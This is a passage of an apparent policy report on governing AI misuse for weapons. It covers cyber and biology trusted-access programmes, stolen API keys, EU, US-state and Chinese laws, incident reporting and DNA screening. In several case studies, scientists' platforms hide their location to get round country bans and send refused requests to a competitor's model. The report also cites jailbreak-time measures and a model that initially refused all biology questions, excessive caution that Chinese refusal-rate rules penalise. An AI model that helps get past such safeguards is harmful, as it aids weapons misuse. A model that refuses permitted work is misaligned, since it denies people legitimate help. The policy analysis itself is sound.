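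Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and the company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

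By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, far more than it could invite one by one.

OpenAI took applications on a larger scale from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and further checks on their identity and device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

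Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access:

| Level | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Main checks | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, a description of the work | No default limit |
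| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Also background checks and proof of the team's experience | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | Also an in-depth review with the US government | 25 |

Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses remain forbidden at every level, and approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service.

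OpenAI offers its biology programmes to organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. Customers may use the programme only for the work in their approved application. They must also say whether they have controls against misuse by their own staff, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions, allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with making weapons. Anthropic worked with the US government to build its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives biologists the professional help that Fable withholds.

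Both companies monitor what vetted users do. Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, with exemptions for some security customers, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI says it monitors institutions with special access closely for abuse. Each company can withdraw access at its "sole discretion", and under OpenAI's biology terms the customer gets no refund. A security team that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days.

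### Government approval of GPT-5.6's first customers

In June 2026 the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, an ordinary commercial model, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The order against Anthropic two weeks earlier had applied to models already on sale.

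About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to release it in stages, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. TechSpot, citing The Information, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Both descriptions could be accurate if officials could remove companies from OpenAI's list. TechSpot says the officials' criteria were unclear.

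The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI complied but said this wasn't how it preferred to release models. It also said the government had not yet written the testing standards that President Trump's June executive order called for. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the strongest version had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but hadn't produced a working attack, so it fell below the company's threshold for critical danger. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions after the Commerce Department tested the model.

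The approved organisations could also get versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. There is a good case for having officials vet those customers. Officials may know that a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which an ID check wouldn't reveal, and unlike OpenAI, they don't earn money from each customer they approve.

Their case for choosing who gets the standard version is weaker. Most companies would use it for harmless work, and the 20 on the list got a head start over competitors, which had no published rules they could meet to qualify. Wybitul's design would have restricted only dangerous categories of answers. Government reviews of Anthropic's most sensitive security customers come closer to this design, because a company that fails one can still use the ordinary models.

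### Stolen accounts and trusted insiders

A vetted account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic's threat report describes extortionists, probably linked to the ShinyHunters group, who broke into companies and stole their API keys, the codes that let software use an AI model on the owner's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the owner had been a vetted security firm, the thieves might also have been able to use the model under the firm's looser safeguards.

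OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a physical security key since September 2026, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic makes Defense customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, which would have cut those three weeks to one unless the thieves could also steal the new key. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys from these customers.

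Better logins don't stop verified users from misusing their access, whether they planned to from the start or decided to later. One of the same extortionists claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Independent researchers who live on such rewards can apply for Defense Access, and a public record of rewards is useful evidence in an application. If the claim is true, this person had a real professional record that could have supported an application, despite also extorting the companies that paid the rewards.

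The companies try to limit the damage from insiders. At the higher access levels, Anthropic caps the number of users and allows only members of the team named in the application. In its biology terms, OpenAI asks about background checks, regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. These measures rely on the customer to police its own staff, so they work poorly if the customer itself can't be trusted.

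### Exclusion and loss of privacy

Large American organisations find these checks easiest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) shows that the model was available only to qualified business customers in the United States from April until September, when OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations first, while it discussed foreign partners with the government. A small security firm without a recognised accreditation can reach the Red Team level, but it needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

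OpenAI gives selected developers and governments working on pandemic preparedness free use of GPT-Rosalind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. An independent biologist would still have to pass the vetting without an institution to vouch for the work. Wybitul notes that certificates available in one country may not exist in another, and proposes that companies manually review applicants who can't get them. Manual review is slow, though. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, but says high demand is making decisions take longer.

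Verification also connects a real name to a record of questions. Both companies use the firm Persona to check identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the ID image and selfie, and that Anthropic can look at them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't train models on them. Anthropic will disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. A scientist's conversations may reveal an unpublished idea for a drug, and a security tester's may reveal how to break into a client's network, so a leak could be harmful even if nobody had misused the model.

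An identity check may also fail to show whether a user is foreign, which is what the government most wants to know. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. It now accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but licences often don't show citizenship.

### Five scientists' projects

Anthropic's threat report also describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. These cases are a useful test of trusted access because the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm."

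In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity, and they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developer built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit research papers from the same project, so Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a proposal.

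Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic describes the researcher's institution as credible and the plan as very early. It suspects from the labels on some data that the group had the virus in its laboratory. The classifiers prevented the researcher from using the stronger models for this work, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help.

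In the third case, someone using a reseller's account had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes and with state support. One told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

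Anthropic established that all five projects got around its ban on use from certain countries. That is poor evidence of a weapons programme, because any scientist in those countries has to hide their location to use Claude. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, though researchers also keep unpublished results vague for ordinary reasons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, the institutions and most of the agents, so outsiders can't check its judgement. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the findings met some scepticism.

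Scientific credentials wouldn't have been enough to decide whether to answer these users either. The bird flu researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-security laboratories. Wybitul's strictest category requires a certificate to handle dangerous pathogens, which shows that a scientist can work with them safely, but a state weapons laboratory could probably obtain one for its staff. Even an honest scientist may not know what the work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

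In practice, these five would have failed a check because of their country, and so would many harmless colleagues. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic, which was already building its own programme for biologists, concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. The cases support a narrower claim. Credential checks work well for excluding amateurs, such as the ChatGPT users who asked how to make poisons, since few of them could have shown a laboratory affiliation. To detect a state programme, the provider has to compare a customer's stated purpose with its later requests to the model. A vaccine laboratory that starts disguising a toxin in its reports would stand out, provided that someone keeps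 the conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case reached Claude through a service that stored no conversations, and its customers were still using that route after the first bans.

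## Laws that require developers to maintain safeguards

AI companies chose most of the safeguards described so far and can loosen them when customers complain. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that limit this freedom without banning any information. The laws require developers of the most capable models to assess how much a model could help someone build a weapon, reduce the risk, and report what they have done. A regulator only has to show that the company skipped a required test, failed to report an incident or broke its own safety rules, whereas a prosecutor under 842(p) would have to prove what someone at the company knew about a particular user. China regulates developers too, but its rules also list content that a chatbot must not produce.

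| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | European Commission, through its AI Office; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
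| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general, alongside a new oversight office; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
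| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Prevent illegal content, pass a security assessment, report illegal use | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; penalties under several laws, up to suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a model exceeds the computing threshold, its provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), and assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

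The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides detail missing from the Act on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to a statement by the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, republished by the Future of Life Institute. A company that signs agrees to examine four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It also agrees to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still binds it, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

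Even a signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as long as it defines and justifies its risk levels. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It also concludes that the AI Office has trouble comparing the evaluations because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The differences are large in practice. Amazon's researchers chose their own threshold for material uplift, and another company could choose a different one. Beam's developers reported a virology score that left out the questions with images, so it can't be compared directly with a score on the full test.

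GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the public version of a model. They cover trusted access programmes less consistently, although users of those programmes get looser safeguards. A reassuring report on the public version may therefore provide little information about the riskier trusted access version. Regulators also have limited information about what companies do when they discover a problem, before or after release.

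GovAI makes nine recommendations and treats five as priorities. It says providers should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, set up procedures for monitoring and reporting incidents after release, report how well their safeguards withstand misuse, report uplift in a standard format, and commit in advance to a specific response for each level of capability. If OpenAI had made that last commitment before it lowered GPT-5's risk rating, it could still have changed the rating, but the AI Office could have seen which safeguards depended on it.

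Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A standard format for uplift is probably the easiest to adopt. Comparing safeguards is harder because there is no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective or how much stronger it should become as models improve (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*). One candidate is the UK institute's measure, the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It would at least distinguish a model that takes half an hour to jailbreak from one that takes five hours.

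The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI to monitor CBRN risks for the Commission. If the same evaluators test every company's model in the same way, the results will be comparable whatever format the companies prefer.

Biological design models may fall outside these duties. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the Act's wording ambiguous on whether it covers ESM3, a leading protein model. They think covering such models would be desirable, because providers would then have to assess and reduce dual-use risks. But ESM3 took roughly 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, and a model that works with proteins isn't obviously "general-purpose". A computing threshold is a poor guide to danger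 when a small, specialised model contains more information about viruses than a large chatbot.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Under New York's definition of such a risk, as described in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

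The definition excludes risks from information that is already public. In SB 53, the exclusion applies to a model's output if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is close to a legal test for uplift. It also partly answers the question Judge Warren left open in the *Progressive* case. If a model assembles scattered public facts into a working method that no book or website contains, the developer probably can't rely on the exclusion, because the method itself isn't publicly available in a similar form.

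A developer also cannot excuse its model because a competitor's model gives the same answer. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's best argument was that weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That argument doesn't count under SB 53's exclusion, which is sensible as a rule for the industry. Otherwise, once one company had released a model with poor safeguards, every other company could stop guarding the same information.

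New York's law closely follows California's, but the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, and the final law has no such ban. New York requires faster reporting than California. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, so the developer can't wait to finish its own investigation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, currently every quarter, of the risks from models they use internally.

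Both states enforce promises that the companies write themselves. A developer can be penalized for breaking a detailed commitment, but the same conduct may not break a vaguer one, so lawyers will advise companies to promise less. The fines do little to offset this. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, compared with $300 million in the EU.

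Publishing the framework still has some value, because competitors, journalists and the company's own staff can compare it with what the company does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help New York's oversight office review the frameworks. The state's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November. An Illinois law, also due to take effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring independent audits.

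Incident reports will give regulators limited information. California's list of critical safety incidents mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a catastrophic risk that came about. The reports probably wouldn't include the hundreds of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, because nobody is known to have been hurt and a plan to poison two parents falls far below the fifty-victim threshold for a catastrophic risk.

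### China's refusal rates

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services forbid content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or undermines the socialist system, among other things. A public chatbot that could influence opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. A national standard in effect since November 2025 describes how to test these chatbots. It is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their filings.

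The standard requires each provider to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. No American or European law sets figures like these, and the 5% limit is unusual because it penalises overcaution. Without it, a company could pass with a model that refused every sensitive question, much as Fable 5 initially did with biology.

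But the percentages count every question equally. A model can fail 15 of 300 questions and still pass, even if all 15 were about weapons. The question banks focus on forbidden political content and discrimination. An earlier technical document from 2024 told developers to pay attention to the risk of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, but set no separate pass mark for it. This may be why ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* judges that China has done worse at keeping its models from giving out dangerous biology, despite stricter rules on what chatbots may say. The measures regulate services for the Chinese public, so a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model's weights gets only the safeguards the developer left in.

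### Voluntary commitments to the White House

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that Congress had not passed a law giving agencies broad authority over AI, either in biology or in general. The administration has relied on voluntary arrangements instead.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order issued on 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The test does not cover biological or chemical weapons. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Ten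 days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law, which that statement does not cover.

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline but kept it private. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed its completion without describing its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the framework isn't classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds are. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes some sense, since a company can't train its model to pass a test it hasn't seen, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,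 2026).

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

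According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a White House meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Six auditors could therefore approve six different levels of protection, and each would be working for the company it judges. The government cannot fine a company under the Accord for missing a deadline. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have been audited might face a deceptive-practices suit like Florida's, but only if a state attorney general chose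 to bring one.

In October 2026, the president announced a federal task force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later, in early 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The AI Responsibility Accord states that its measures might eventually become law.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would be the strictest of the proposed federal laws. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies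 would have to be able to cut off users, suspend risky uses and shut a model down completely.

The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, starting with milder ones such as slowing the model or limiting its abilities. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. Unlike the June export order, the bill would give officials options short of losing the whole product. If it had been law, officials could perhaps have ordered Anthropic to suspend one kind of cybersecurity work for everyone, which would have dealt with the jailbreak more directly than a ban on foreigners.

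The bill would also require companies to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model's weights. A much more modest earlier proposal, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act of 2024, would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities and to study voluntary incident reporting. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

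In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three biosecurity bills: the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*). The company says the bills will help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. Infobae's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) adds that they concern the defensive technology that AI could help create.

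Judging by the bills' names, the defensive part is probably larger. The Congressional Research Service describes one Senate bill, apparently the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, as directing NIST to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. That would help researchers develop vaccines, but it would also help developers train more capable biological models, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to refuse any requests. OpenAI would have to do more under another bill it supports, the Frontier Act. It backs a provision that would require leading developers to accept independent evaluators inside their companies, who could see problems that a published report leaves out.

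Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Infobae reports that the president opposes regulating the industry because he thinks it would slow the United States in its competition with China.

### Telling the police about dangerous requests

None of the American laws described here requires an AI company to tell the police that a user has asked how to make a weapon. The closest requirement is in New York, where a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California has a similar rule. Both states define an incident in the same narrow way, so a threatening conversation alone probably doesn't trigger either rule. When OpenAI found the user who had asked about ricin and written about killing their parents, it could legally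 close the account without telling anyone.

China requires a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to restrict or suspend the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

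One argument for requiring American AI companies to report dangerous users is that the company may be the only one who knows about them. If it only refuses a would-be poisoner or closes the account, that person can still try another chatbot or a library. The police can visit the person, and may already have a complaint from a relative. Companies also have reasons not to report voluntarily, since every report records something their product was asked to do, or did. American law already requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and a 2024 law extended the duty to child trafficking and enticement. Platforms sent 105,877 reports in 2025, more than twelve times as many as before, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

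That comparison has limits. An abuse image is illegal in itself and software can match it against known files, whereas a question about ricin is legal and usually comes from a student, a novelist or a worried parent. With its stricter classifier, the hypothetical chatbot service described earlier blocked about 50,000 requests a day, of which about 100 were harmful. If it reported every block, it would exceed the platforms' total for 2025 in a little over two days, and the police would have no realistic way to find the harmful requests.

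If a law penalizes companies for failing to report dangerous users but not for reporting harmless ones, they will report too many people. Police would then question some harmless users about things like a chemistry question they had asked. Researchers and patients would learn to avoid certain subjects, while the people most worried about being reported would switch to models running on their own computers, where no company could report them.

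A law that compels companies to search their users' conversations could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, because courts may treat the search as the government's own and require a warrant. The child-protection law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the material they find but not to search for it. A similar law for chatbots would give companies a reason not to monitor users, as 842(p) does.

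A narrow duty would meet most of these objections. Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California psychotherapists have had to take steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A similar rule for AI companies could apply only when an employee has reviewed a conversation and found both a request for help with a weapon and a sign that the user means to hurt someone. It would cover the user who wrote about killing their parents but not a student who asked how ricin works. The rule would still miss attackers who say nothing about their plans. The law would also need to require companies to review the most alarming cases, or they would stop reviewing conversations.

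### Models that no provider controls

Reporting, monitoring and emergency shutdown all depend on a provider running the model, so they stop working once a developer has released the weights. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork but not from the duties on systemic risk, so the developer must assess and reduce the danger before release, after which the law can do little. The Kill Switch bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down completely, which they couldn't do with an open-weight model. Read literally, the bill would stop the companies it covers from releasing one.

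Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that someone who significantly changes a general-purpose model's abilities or risks may legally become its provider and take on responsibility for it. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning takes only a tiny fraction of that. A business that sells the altered model may have other duties, but an attacker who keeps it for private use won't report it to the AI Office.

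Many open-weight models also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that matched some of the best American ones when it came out in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Lower thresholds would cover more such models, along with many harmless ones, and would go out of date as training methods improved.

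### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a design for a virus from an open-weight model may still need to buy the DNA. A supplier that screens the order can stop them, whether the design came from a chatbot, a scientific paper or a leaked file. This is the main reason so many people who disagree about regulating AI support screening DNA orders. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis supported an open letter that asked for compulsory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

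Many suppliers of synthetic DNA voluntarily screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a supplier finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. But Jason Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

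Under the White House policy of 5 November 2026, DNA suppliers that want to sell to anyone with federal life-science funding must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that funded buyers who buy from other suppliers can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

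A privately funded laboratory, a company or a person working at home can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. The policy is therefore weakest against a lone attacker without a federal grant. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, includes other objections from American experts. Kevin Esvelt notes that the policy exempts short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that there are ways to alter a pathogen without ordering DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do quickly without an assured budget.

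AI may also help people get past the screening. Screening flags sequences that resemble known threats, but a design model can change a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. NIST has warned that current tools could miss such designs. The new policy has NIST attack the screening tools to find weaknesses. This should help, but screening will have to improve as fast as the design models do.

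Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The Senate's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would have the Commerce Department require every supplier to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the two bills early in 2027. California is considering its own version.

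Even imperfect screening is worth having. In the earlier calculation, modest AI help at each of seven steps raised an attacker's chance of success from under 1% to about 9%. If screening stopped nine out of ten attempts, a hypothetical but not absurd rate, the chance would fall to about 0.9%, close to where it was without AI. This applies only to attacks that need synthetic DNA, which excludes cyberattacks and most chemical weapons.

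It also holds only if the attacker can't order from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will adopt them to keep American customers. This incentive gives suppliers that sell mainly at home almost no reason to screen. ChinaTalk therefore proposes adding DNA screening to the agenda for talks between Washington and Beijing, since screening would put little burden on either country's AI industry.

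## Making the AI system a legal person that bears liability

If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the victims can sue the attacker, who may be dead or have no money, or the developer, who will answer that nobody at the company knew of the plan. Some lawyers and politicians have considered letting victims also sue the AI system itself. The law would first have to make the system a legal person with its own money. This change could prevent attacks only if the prospect of paying or being punished led somebody to improve the safeguards, because legal personhood alone wouldn't keep dangerous knowledge from anyone.

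### What the law means by a person

A company is the most familiar legal person that isn't human. It can own a building, owe money to a bank, sue a supplier and be sued by a customer in its own name. Its debts and contracts continue after its founder dies. If it fails, the shareholders normally lose only what they paid for their shares, a rule called limited liability.

A company does not need a mind to be a legal person. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, traces the idea to the Roman *persona ficta*, which let towns and religious bodies act in law. Lawmakers later extended personhood to guilds, companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River. Baeyaert argues that they did so for practical reasons, such as keeping obligations in force when members changed, and not because they thought a guild had moral worth.

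*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes persons that the law creates, and can abolish, from human beings, whose existence it merely recognises. Proposals to make AI systems liable mostly concern created persons. Everything that isn't a person is an object, and when an object does harm, courts look for a person behind it, such as the manufacturer of a car or the owner of a dog. The paper finds that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. Old American cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* name objects as defendants, but the court was deciding who had a right to the wine, not holding the casks responsible.

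The main argument for legal personhood is that AI systems sometimes act in ways nobody intended or predicted, leaving a "responsibility gap" in which the law can't fairly blame any person for the harm. For dangerous knowledge, this gap is fairly small in civil law. The developer may not foresee a particular answer, but it knows that its model might explain how to make a weapon, and it tests for this before release. The gap is wider in criminal law, because perhaps nobody at the company had the mental state that the crime requires.

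### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) passed a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study ways of compensating people harmed by robots. Members of the Parliament were thinking mainly of machines such as self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots.

One option was compulsory insurance, which producers or owners would buy much as drivers do. A compensation fund would pay when no insurance covered the damage. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the fund's contributors and the limit on payments for property damage. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might get limited liability in return. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage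 they may cause".

Only that last option requires legal personhood. Cars already have registration numbers and compulsory insurance without being legal persons. The resolution was also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It didn't bind the Commission, and it stated that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

Parliament also opposed restricting damages just because a non-human agent had caused the harm, except where the harm was to property. On that principle, an electronic person would owe a murder victim's family full damages, but whether the family received them would depend on how much money was in the fund.

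### A lawsuit against a chatbot

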